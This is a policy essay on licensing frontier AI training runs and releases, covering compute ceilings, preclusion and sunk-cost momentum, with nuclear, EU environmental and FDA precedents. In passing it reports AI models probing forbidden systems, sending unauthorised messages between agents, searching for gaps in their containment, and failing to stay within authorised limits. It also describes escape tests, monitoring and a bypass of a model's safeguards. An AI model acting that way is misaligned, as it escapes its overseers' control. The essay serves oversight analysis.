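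An obvious weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company. Outsiders are starting to see more of the evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four research organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether training gave the models reasons to undermine their developer's safeguards, and whether anyone would notice if they tried. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence. None of the four organisations can stop a run. To turn OpenAI's procedure into a licence review, a government would have to give an outside authority that power.

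### What a safety case for training could contain

A safety case usually concerns a system that someone wants to deploy in a particular setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes designing and training a model.

A training run takes place on the developer's own computers, so the developer has to show that the run will be safe, not that the finished model will be safe for the public. The run must be safe even if the model behaves badly, because the model can't get out, monitors will notice if it tries, and staff can stop it quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's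 expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power it monitors. According to IT之家, the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A developer can test most of this before the run. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest existing models try to escape from its research systems. But the model in training may become better at escaping than any model that has tested the defences. OpenAI had also tested and approved its isolation before the July incident. Its September guidelines advise developers to repeat the tests with partly trained versions of the new model, which helps, but developers get this evidence only after the run has started.

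The proposal also avoids the hardest case, which is review before pretraining. At that stage reviewers have only the developer's plans, its previous models and any smaller models it has trained to test its methods. Reinforcement learning begins after pretraining, so by then reviewers have a model to examine.

### Forecasting a model from smaller ones

Developers can use small training runs to forecast a large model's loss, but Pachocki concedes that loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Outsiders can't check his figures because they come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

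Forecasts work better when a new model closely resembles the last one. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that small improvements on it were unlikely to make AI dangerous by automating research or spreading by itself. When METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a time horizon of 162 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged the model low-risk. This was a modest success, but the uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes, so the true value could have been less than half the estimate or more than double it.

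Checking a forecast's accuracy also requires measuring the finished model. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times its lowest. Forecasts of 15 hours and 200 hours would both have fallen within that range, so a regulator would have had no good way to tell which forecasting method to trust for the next model.

Behaviour is probably even harder to forecast. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more common as training went on. A reviewer who looked only at an early version would have seen a better-behaved model. Reviewers also can't assume that a new model will behave as well as its predecessor. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra.

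Developers can get better evidence by increasing the size of training runs gradually. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. A licensing authority could require this, though each step would take time and the largest run could still produce something that the smaller ones hadn't.

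How much an early review protects people depends on what the authority accepts as proof. If a developer had to show before pretraining that the finished model would be safe, the review would in practice stop much the same models as a ceiling. If the authority instead accepted evidence that the data centre was secure, it could approve some of those training runs, but it would rely on defences that had not yet been tested against a model that capable.

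## Whether an early plan leaves the later review anything to decide

A review before training protects people only if the regulator is free to refuse, and a ceiling that lawmakers set years earlier might remove that freedom. Suppose a law forbids training with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer applies to train a model with 9 × 10^24. The developer's lawyers could argue that the legislature has already decided how much compute is too much, so the regulator has no authority to reconsider the question. Even a regulator with full power to refuse might assume that anything below the limit is safe.

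An early plan could limit the later review in three ways. The law could bar the reviewer from reconsidering the plan's ceiling (preclusion). The reviewer could be free to reconsider it but still judge each model by its distance from that ceiling (anchoring). The reviewer could also lose staff or legal powers because lawmakers think the plan has dealt with the danger. Preclusion is the easiest to examine because lawmakers in other fields have written it into their rules.

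### Reactor sites and reactor designs

American nuclear regulation has unusually explicit rules on when an early decision prevents a later review from reopening a question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) created the regulations in 10 CFR Part 52, which let companies settle some questions before they apply to build a reactor. Under the older two-step procedure, major questions could stay open until the plant was nearly finished. An early site permit approves a place for a reactor, and a design certification approves a standard design that several companies may then build.

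When a company with a site permit applies for its licence, the Commission "shall treat as resolved" whatever it settled in the permit proceeding, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of early site permit determinations*. Opponents can still argue that the proposed reactor doesn't fit the site characteristics in the permit, or that the company hasn't met the permit's conditions. They can also raise significant new information about environmental effects, and new information that substantially changes the basis for emergency planning. Anyone may petition the Commission to change or revoke the permit. The Commission can also impose new terms whenever it finds them necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety, and the rule doesn't require new evidence.

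Certified designs are harder to reopen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of standard design certifications*, the Commission can change one only by making a new rule, with public notice and comment, and only on one of seven grounds, such as correcting a material error or making a substantial safety improvement that justifies its cost. The change then applies to every plant that uses the design, except where the change has become technically irrelevant. To change a single plant, the Commission must also find special circumstances and consider whether they outweigh any safety lost when the plants are no longer identical.

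One member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, voting for a revision of Part 52, said that settling questions early gives companies a stable process and means the agency doesn't have to write a second environmental study of a site it has already studied.

These rules are reasonable because the Commission has examined the particular site or design before it closes the question. A legislature that forbids models above 10^25 FLOP hasn't examined any of the models below that limit, most of which don't exist yet. A site's geology also changes very slowly, whereas somebody may find a way to make a model much more capable within months. The nuclear rules are a good precedent for closing questions that an authority has answered, but setting a compute ceiling doesn't establish whether any particular model is safe.

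The rules for certified designs would suit safeguards better than models. A regulator could examine a monitoring system or an isolated training cluster once, then let several developers use it without having to defend it again. If someone found a way around the monitor, the regulator would have to correct it at every company that used it, just as the Commission corrects a certified design at every reactor built to it. Even this analogy has a serious weakness, because some AI models have searched for gaps in their containment, which reactors don't do.

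### Wind farms without their own assessment

European environmental law shows that a plan can come before a project review without replacing it. Under the EU's *Directive 2001/42/EC* (2001), governments must study the likely environmental effects of plans for energy, transport, land use and several other sectors before adopting them. Lawyers call this study a strategic environmental assessment. A motorway or power station that follows from the plan may then need its own environmental impact assessment.

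The directive requires governments to avoid duplicating work between levels of planning, so the study of a national plan can leave some details to the study of a regional one. Studying a plan doesn't preclude assessing a project later, because the directive expressly preserves the separate duty to assess projects. Governments must also monitor a plan's effects after they adopt it, so they can notice and respond to harm they didn't foresee.

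The EU went much further for renewable energy in *Directive (EU) 2023/2413* (2023), which has governments designate "renewables acceleration areas" where they expect projects to do little environmental harm. The plan for each area gets a strategic assessment, but the projects in it are exempt from their own impact assessments, as Lozano Cutanda explains in *Directive (EU) 2023/2413* (2024). According to e-mc2's *Renewable energy directive*, the projects are also exempt from the usual assessment of their effects on Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected natural sites. Authorities still screen applications quickly for significant harm not foreseen in the plan, and they can require a full assessment if they find it very likely.

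An AI law could copy this arrangement by naming a range of compute in which developers need no review, but the analogy is weak. A planner can have the birds in a valley counted before designating it, whereas nobody can measure the abilities of future models. A badly placed wind farm also does most of its damage in one area, while a dangerous model could do damage wherever someone had access to it.

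### How a review can shrink without any bar

On 20 April 2010 an explosion at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and began an enormous spill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*, the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had addressed the environmental effects four times. It had prepared two full impact statements and a shorter assessment. But it approached the company's exploration plan, the first step at which anyone would drill, with a categorical exclusion, which exempts a whole class of decisions from individual assessment.

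The earlier reviews may not have examined spills closely either. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* describes the agency's spill analysis at the planning and leasing stages as cursory and over-optimistic. If that is right, the agency assessed the danger only in general terms, then exempted the one decision specific enough for a close review.

No court or statute had forbidden the agency to look again, and it appears to have followed its own procedures. Because of pending lawsuits, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that reviewed those procedures, didn't judge whether the individual analyses were adequate. But it recommended more extensive reviews before the agency issued permits, according to Akin Gump's *CEQ Announces Expansion of NEPA Review for Oil and Gas Drilling*. We can't know whether a fuller review of the exploration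 plan would have prevented the blowout. One accident also isn't enough to show how often staged reviews become thinner, or whether others have become better focused.

The same thing could happen with AI. Legislators might accept a fairly high ceiling because they expected reviewers to catch any dangerous models below it, and reviewers might approve those models quickly because they assumed legislators had chosen a safe ceiling.

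Anchoring might encourage such an assumption. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. A regulator has much better evidence than these people had. It would also be reasonable for a regulator to give a ceiling some weight, because the ceiling, unlike the wheel, carries some information about where lawmakers thought the danger began. The experiment makes it plausible that regulators would give the ceiling too much weight, but it doesn't show that they do.

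The risk that a ceiling would lead to staff cuts is more speculative. A budget committee might question paying for hundreds of examiners when the law already forbids the most dangerous models, but it might also decide that a ceiling needs more inspectors. A loss of legal powers is easier to document, because clauses in several American drafts would cause it.

### A model just below the ceiling

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP doesn't imply that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 is acceptable. The difference is also too small to matter much, because the European Commission tolerates a 30% error in estimates of training compute. A model that its developer estimated at 9 × 10^24 could have used about 1.2 × 10^25.

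Progress in algorithms makes the gap smaller still. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls by a tenth in:

ln(10 ÷ 9) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.096 years ≈ 35 days

A legal model could therefore match one that would have broken the law five weeks earlier.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a model just below the ceiling would still need the inspectors' approval. But if a law set only a ceiling, the model would be allowed without anyone having judged it.

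Lawmakers could also require the regulator to presume that a model below the ceiling is safe unless the regulator has evidence that it isn't. This would move the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator.

### Clauses that would close a question

The FRONTIER Act sets no fixed ceiling on compute, but at least five clauses in its July version, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would each settle a question in advance and keep someone from deciding it later.

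| Clause | Who could not decide again | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Override of state law | states, on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | general laws, rules for users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Exclusive federal power | federal officials acting outside the bill's emergency procedure, on imminent catastrophic risk | restrictions for other reasons |
| Repeat orders | the Secretary of Commerce, on the same facts | a new provisional order if the facts are materially different |
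| Compute threshold | the Commerce Department, which may not lower it | increases, which it must consider every two years |
| Immunity for auditors | courts, on most claims against a licensed auditor | wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

The override would reach further than its headings suggest, because it defines outside auditing to include any requirement that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state therefore probably couldn't introduce a licence for frontier models, although the bill doesn't create a federal one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But the bill forbids only "new" obligations, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers laws already in force. Ordinary negligence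 law would probably survive, since it doesn't single out AI developers.

An earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, had a three-year override. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This could cover all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date at least forces Congress to consider the question again, but the override in the July bill has none, so states would have to wait for Congress to repeal it. Trahan's later revision drops the override.

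Two other drafts would settle some of the same questions. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws and bar all federal agencies and officials from suspending a model except through the Commerce Department and a judge. In June, the company had written that states should keep their full authority if there were no strong federal law. That position is consistent with its draft only if the draft, which contains a narrow emergency power, counts as a strong law.

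The FRONTIER Act's clause on exclusive federal power would end some improvised orders. If the bill passed, the White House could no longer turn to export controls, as it did in June, on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, however, the clause restricts officials only when they rely substantially on that reason. An official who gave a less alarming reason might still be free to use another law.

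The ban on lowering the compute threshold is also odd, because when the department sets the threshold it must consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

The immunity clause is a compliance defence, which protects someone who followed the required procedure from liability for what went wrong. Under the bill, a licensed auditor could approve a company's safeguards, miss a serious danger, and owe the victims nothing. Even the exception for wilful misconduct wouldn't apply if the auditor had acted consistently with its obligations and the department's guidance. Without this protection, few organisations might want the job, since a single claim could bankrupt them. The auditor would still have a reason to be careful, because the department must revoke its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and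 recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The immunity doesn't extend to the developer, though a favourable audit would presumably help it in court. Europe's AI Act gives developers a weaker defence. If they follow a harmonised European standard, the law presumes they have met the duties the standard covers. Such a defence is only as good as the standard, and standards bodies would have to update the standard quickly to keep developers from relying on methods that no longer worked.

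### What a regulator gains from a closed question

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that some questions should be settled before any company applies. A regulator that judges one model at a time can allow a large total increase without meaning to. If it approves ten models in a row, each trained with 30% more compute than the last, it has allowed a nearly 14-fold increase (1.3^10 ≈ 13.8). Each time, the developer could truthfully say that the new model was only slightly larger than one the regulator had already accepted. With a ceiling, the regulator wouldn't have to argue about where to stop, because it couldn't approve a model above the limit.

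Rules are also easier to write impartially before anyone knows which company will gain or lose by them. The nuclear commissioner who backed the revision of Part 52 wanted to finish changing the rules before the agency began reviewing new applications.

A plan can also make the later review more demanding by stating what a developer must show. For example, a law could require developers below the ceiling to prove that partly trained versions of the model had failed to escape the training cluster, and that thieves couldn't copy its weights. The reviewers would then assess the quality of this evidence instead of debating whether the world needed a more capable model, a political question that technical staff are poorly placed to answer.

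These are good arguments for restricting the regulator in one direction only. It could not approve a model above the ceiling, but it could still refuse one below it. The nuclear and renewable energy rules mostly work the other way, because they protect a builder from new demands by the authorities. Anyone who copied their wording for an AI ceiling would give developers the same protection, perhaps without intending to.

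### Keeping the review open

A law that sets a ceiling could state that staying under the ceiling is not evidence of safety, much as the 2001 directive leaves project assessments intact. If lawmakers want to settle some questions permanently, they could list only those that an authority has examined. The list could include the reliability of a particular monitoring system, but not the safety of every model below 10^25 FLOP.

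New evidence should be able to reopen even the questions on the list. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules have a fairly good mechanism for this. If new information, an unexpected ability or a change to the model invalidates an earlier finding, the auditor has seven days to report this to the company and the department. The company then has seven days to tell the auditor what it will do, and the auditor has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The department must receive the company's response and the auditor's opinion within three weeks of the company receiving the report.

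A right to reopen a decision on new evidence is of little use if nobody is allowed to look for that evidence. The bill therefore lets the department order a new assessment at any time, for example to check an auditor's results, without first showing that anything has changed. An AI law could also borrow the nuclear exception for adequate protection, which would let a regulator correct a mistaken approval without new evidence.

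Drafters would need to define "new evidence" carefully. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model, loses the hearing, and a month later a researcher finds a prompt that makes the model design a pathogen. Although the model hasn't changed, the discovery would probably count as a materially different fact and allow a second provisional order. A better analysis of the original test results might not, even if it revealed the same danger.

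If a regulator reopened questions too easily, companies couldn't rely on any approval. But a developer that replaces its models every few months needs certainty for a much shorter time than a utility that spends billions on a reactor and needs the decision about its site to stand for decades. An AI regulator can therefore reopen questions more readily than a nuclear one, though it would have to do so before a developer published a model's weights.

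## Whether money and models already committed decide the review

A regulator may be legally free to refuse a model and still feel unable to. By the time it reviews the finished model, investors have paid for the data centre, the developer has paid for the training, and customers are waiting. Some critics of late reviews make the argument from momentum, that refusal would by then cause too much loss to be a real option. If they are right, whoever allowed the data centre or the training run has in effect approved the model too.

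Money already spent can change a regulator's decision even if the regulator correctly treats it as gone. Suppose a project costs $5 billion to build, brings benefits worth $6 billion and carries an expected harm of $2 billion. Before construction, approval would leave the public $1 billion worse off, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits refuses. After construction, the $5 billion is spent whatever the regulator decides, and approval is worth $4 billion. The same regulator, with the same evidence and no bias, now approves. It would give the same answer at both stages if it applied a fixed limit on risk and ignored the benefits.

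### A reactor built at its owner's risk

American nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1950s. Under the two-step system used before site permits and certified designs, a company built its plant under a construction permit, then needed a separate licence to operate it.

The first contested case concerned a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder, a relatively new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a provisional construction permit that August without first holding a public hearing. Its own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three trade unions objected.

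After long hearings, the Commission confirmed the permit in 1959. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site, but postponed a definitive finding on the actual reactor until the company applied to operate it. The permit also let the Commission reopen the case for new evidence before then, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). The court set the permit aside because it thought the Commission had to make the definitive finding before construction.

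In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had chosen a step-by-step procedure. Reactor designs were changing fast, and engineers might solve a seemingly impossible problem while building the plant, so the Commission had good reason to make its final decision later. Companies had complained to Congress in 1954 that they might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress left that part of the bill unchanged.

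The unions doubted that the Commission would ignore an enormous investment. Brennan replied that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, as the government and the company both conceded, and that he would not assume it would exceed its powers. The company, he said, was building at its own risk. Before the reactor could run at full power, there would be a safety report, public hearings, a chance to go to court, and several stages of increasing output with a hearing at each.

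Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to save the investment and partly to the agency's need to protect its own reputation after allowing construction: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas also quoted Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had warned in 1954 that the Commission would face considerable pressure to license a completed plant, "and justifiably so".

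Brennan described what the Commission could lawfully consider, while Douglas predicted what its members would do. A ban on considering the investment is hard to enforce, because commissioners can always give safety reasons for approving a plant they would have refused before it was built.

The Commission licensed the reactor in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, apparently without causing contamination outside the containment building. In 1972 the Commission refused to extend the licence, and the plant closed. The accident fits Douglas's prediction but doesn't prove it, since the Commission might have approved the same design before anyone had built it.

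### A finished plant that closed

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a counterexample. The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit in 1973 and spent more than $5 billion on the plant, against an early estimate of under $100 million. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal rules required better emergency plans for people living near reactors. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area, and New York State refused to approve the company's plan. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar for dismantling. Customers paid for much of the loss through higher electricity bills.

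Shoreham shows that spending $5 billion on a nuclear plant doesn't guarantee its approval. But the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, never refused the plant a licence. The commission allowed low-power tests in 1985 and changed its rules in 1987 so that it could license a plant without local governments' cooperation. It issued a full-power licence in April 1989, after the company and the state had agreed to close the plant. The opposition came from a county and a state that had not issued the construction permit. This is consistent with Douglas's remark about white elephants, and it suggests that a government should have one body approve an AI model's training and another approve its release.

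### When the agency has already made a promise

An agency's own commitments can also create momentum. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, had hunted whales for about 1,500 years before they stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had almost wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the whales had recovered, the tribe asked the US government to help it get an international quota of up to five whales a year. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to request the quota.

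NOAA published a draft environmental assessment only in August 1997, after opponents had complained. It signed a second contract that October, completed the assessment four days later, and found that the hunt would have no significant environmental impact. The international meeting that granted the quota began the next day.

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that NOAA's environmental assessment had come too late. An agency must study environmental effects before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and they held that NOAA had made one when it signed the first contract. An unfavourable finding might have forced NOAA to break its contract, and Judge Stephen Trott, who wrote the opinion, thought it highly likely that this risk had slanted the assessment.

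Trott relied partly on an earlier case in which the Forest Service wanted to build a logging road before studying the effects of the logging. The court had ruled that the road "swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales", even if the sales would have seemed a bad idea before anyone had paid for a road.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, though he called the question of timing close. He noted that the majority found nothing wrong with the assessment itself. He argued that agencies usually want a particular result when they begin a study, and that if courts punish them for having a preference, they will stop putting it in writing. He also denied that NOAA had committed itself irrevocably, because it still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt a whale, and no court would have forced it to carry out the contract.

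Kleinfeld asked whether NOAA could still legally refuse, while Trott asked whether the contract had made refusal so difficult that the assessment was no longer fair. By Kleinfeld's standard, a licence review of an AI model is genuine as long as the regulator can say no, however much the developer has spent. By Trott's standard, the review would probably be unfair if the government had already signed a contract promising to support the company's future model. But Trott limited the ruling to the unusual facts of the case and accepted that an agency may prefer one outcome before it begins a study. The ruling is therefore little help when an AI developer has risked its own money and the government has promised nothing, as with the reactor near Detroit.

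The majority doubted whether NOAA could now produce an honest assessment, but it only ordered the agency to try again and, if anyone sued, to prove that the new assessment was objective. In its second assessment, NOAA still said it aimed to accommodate treaty whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible". That aim was not necessarily improper, because an 1855 treaty gives the tribe whaling rights, but NOAA had hardly reconsidered the question from the beginning. Opponents sued again, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit required the full environmental impact statement that it had declined to order in 2000.

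### Why a low refusal rate proves little

If earlier investment usually decides the outcome, late reviews should rarely end in refusal. Drug approvals are a useful test, because companies spend years on trials before they apply. In a 2014 article in the medical journal JAMA, Sacks and colleagues followed 302 applications to the FDA for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half on the first attempt and 73.5% in the end, which left about a quarter unapproved even though the companies had already paid for years of trials.

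Much lower refusal rates wouldn't show that a regulator was giving in to pressure. Suppose companies plan 100 AI models, 20 of them unsafe. Under a strict regulator, the developers of 18 unsafe models never apply because they expect to fail. The regulator refuses the other two, so its refusal rate is 2.4% of 82 applications. Under a lenient regulator, all 100 developers apply and only two of the unsafe models are refused, a rate of 2%. The rates are almost the same, but the strict regulator keeps all 20 unsafe models off the market, while the lenient one lets 18 through.

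A count of licence refusals can mislead, as two nuclear plants show. In January 1984 a federal licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. Byron passed further inspections, got its licence and ran for decades. The same month, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which was about 97% complete and had serious construction problems, decided to convert it to burn coal. The count would include Byron but leave out Zimmer, because Zimmer was never refused a licence.

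A better study would compare equally safe projects that had cost different amounts and check whether regulators refused the expensive ones less often. There have been too few formal reviews of AI models to do this.

### What AI companies have committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The total covers more than frontier AI, but much of it pays for data centres and chips, often before anyone has trained the models that will use them. The data centres resemble the Forest Service's road in this respect.

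However, the $725 billion total is a poor measure of the pressure to approve any one model. If the regulator refuses a model, the data centre can still run an older one or a safer version, whereas a reactor that can't get a licence is close to worthless. A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so at the same cost per operation a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, or 0.14% of the total. That estimate leaves out staff and earlier experiments.

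The pressure would be far greater if a regulator refused a whole generation of models, because investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models. A new ceiling would meet the same resistance if it were below what companies had built their data centres to train. This resistance is also a reason to adopt a ceiling early, before companies spend even more.

A developer that has to wait also loses ground to its rivals. Dario Amodei says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Because this is a future loss rather than money already spent, it puts pressure on an early review as well as a late one.

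### Models stopped after training

Despite these pressures, governments and developers stopped several models in 2026. The three stops below came at different stages. The companies don't appear to have published what these models cost.

| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | What the developer had already paid for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | the US government | training and public launch | both models returned within three weeks |
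| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | training and internal tests | OpenAI shelved the October release |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | preparation, but no pretraining | the start moved to January or later |

The June suspension is the clearest evidence that prior commitments do not decide the review, because Anthropic had already released both models. They had been out for three days, according to Asia Times, when the government's letter arrived on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around a model's safeguards. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended it for everyone in order to comply.

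In late June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

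Momentum could explain this, since the officials judging the model also wanted the American industry to succeed. But according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic had added classifiers, filters that identify and block harmful requests, to catch attempted cyberattacks. An older model would handle some routine programming requests while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The company also promised the government access to future models before their release.

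Londoño found no public standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes solved the problem or merely gave officials a reason to back down. If the government had published a test that Fable failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June, the quick return would look like a successful review.

OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted partners access to GPT-5.6 while the model was on hold at the government's request. CNA reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the value of extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing its customers.

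OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so shelving it is evidence against a strong version of the view that past spending determines whether a model is released.

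The decision was probably easier because OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new flagship to sell. The choice might have been much harder if OpenAI had needed GPT-6.1 Astra to catch up with a competitor. The company was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and releasing a model with a known fault could have harmed it.

Anthropic has also held back models after training them. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had another model, stronger than those it had released, and no current plans to offer it outside the company. Anthropic had become less confident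 in its assessment of the risks because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

Staff may still be able to use an unreleased model for research or to help build its successor, which recovers some of the cost of training. A ban on internal use would remove that benefit and meet more resistance. The June order restricted internal use in part, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September went further, but the company chose when to end it.

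### A training run postponed

Anthropic's postponed model was the only one of the three that its developer stopped before pretraining. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had probably reserved chips for the run, but it could use them for other work in the meantime, and it had no finished model to write off.

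Amodei called six weeks substantial because competitors are so close. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks in late 2026 produced roughly as much improvement on those tasks as 12 weeks had a year earlier.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had listed on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. But the price rise is weak evidence that delays cost nothing. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for the offering. A major index provider was also adding the stock to its indexes on the day of the announcement,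 so funds that track them had to buy it.

The blog mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept selling its newest products throughout. The episode shows that a developer can postpone a run with little disruption before it starts, but it doesn't show that the company would cancel the run.

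In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that the safety levels in Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company in advance, so that it would have to keep its promises even if they became expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. The company admits that this leaves it some flexibility and that people will disagree about what counts as a strong case.

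Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Keeping that promise would require a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay, and the company itself would have to decide when the promise applied.

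## Rules fixed in advance, discretion later, and mixtures of the two

Economists have asked for decades when people should bind themselves in advance, as Amodei's promise is meant to bind Anthropic, and when they should decide later. Their theories help to identify which facts matter for regulating AI, but don't settle how to do it.

### What it costs to decide early

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished two kinds of law by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know what it forbids before they set out. If the law instead bans driving at an excessive speed, it sets a standard, and a court decides afterwards whether 60 was excessive on that road. In these terms, a compute ceiling is a rule and a licence review usually applies a standard.

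Somebody has to work out what is safe under either a rule or a standard. With a rule, lawmakers do most of this work once, at the start. With a standard, the regulator repeats much of it for every case, and companies pay lawyers to predict the result. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be cheaper when the same kind of conduct happens often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

Suppose the research needed to set a good ceiling costs $50 million, checking each model against it costs $500,000, and a full review costs $5 million per model. The ceiling is then cheaper if it covers at least 12 models. The 81 models above 10^26 FLOP projected by the end of 2028 would favour the ceiling if the research stayed valid. If better algorithms forced lawmakers to repeat the research every 15 months, the ceiling would be cheaper only if at least 12 models appeared in each period. But these costs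 are tiny compared with the harm from a wrong decision about a dangerous model, so Kaplow's argument probably matters less for frontier AI than for speeding.

### Why a regulator who can reconsider may give way

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can do worse overall by making the best available decision every time. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses. The government wants people to believe it won't pay for dams there. Once houses exist, though, protecting them is worth the cost, so a sensible government builds the dams. People foresee this and build there. If the government had been unable to change its mind, they would have built somewhere else.

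An AI regulator could face the same problem. In the earlier example of a $5 billion project, a regulator that weighed costs against benefits would refuse the project before construction and approve it afterwards. It could do so without being weak, corrupt or badly informed. Justice Douglas worried that money already spent would sway the regulator. Under Kydland and Prescott's theory, the developer may also spend the money because it expects this to happen.

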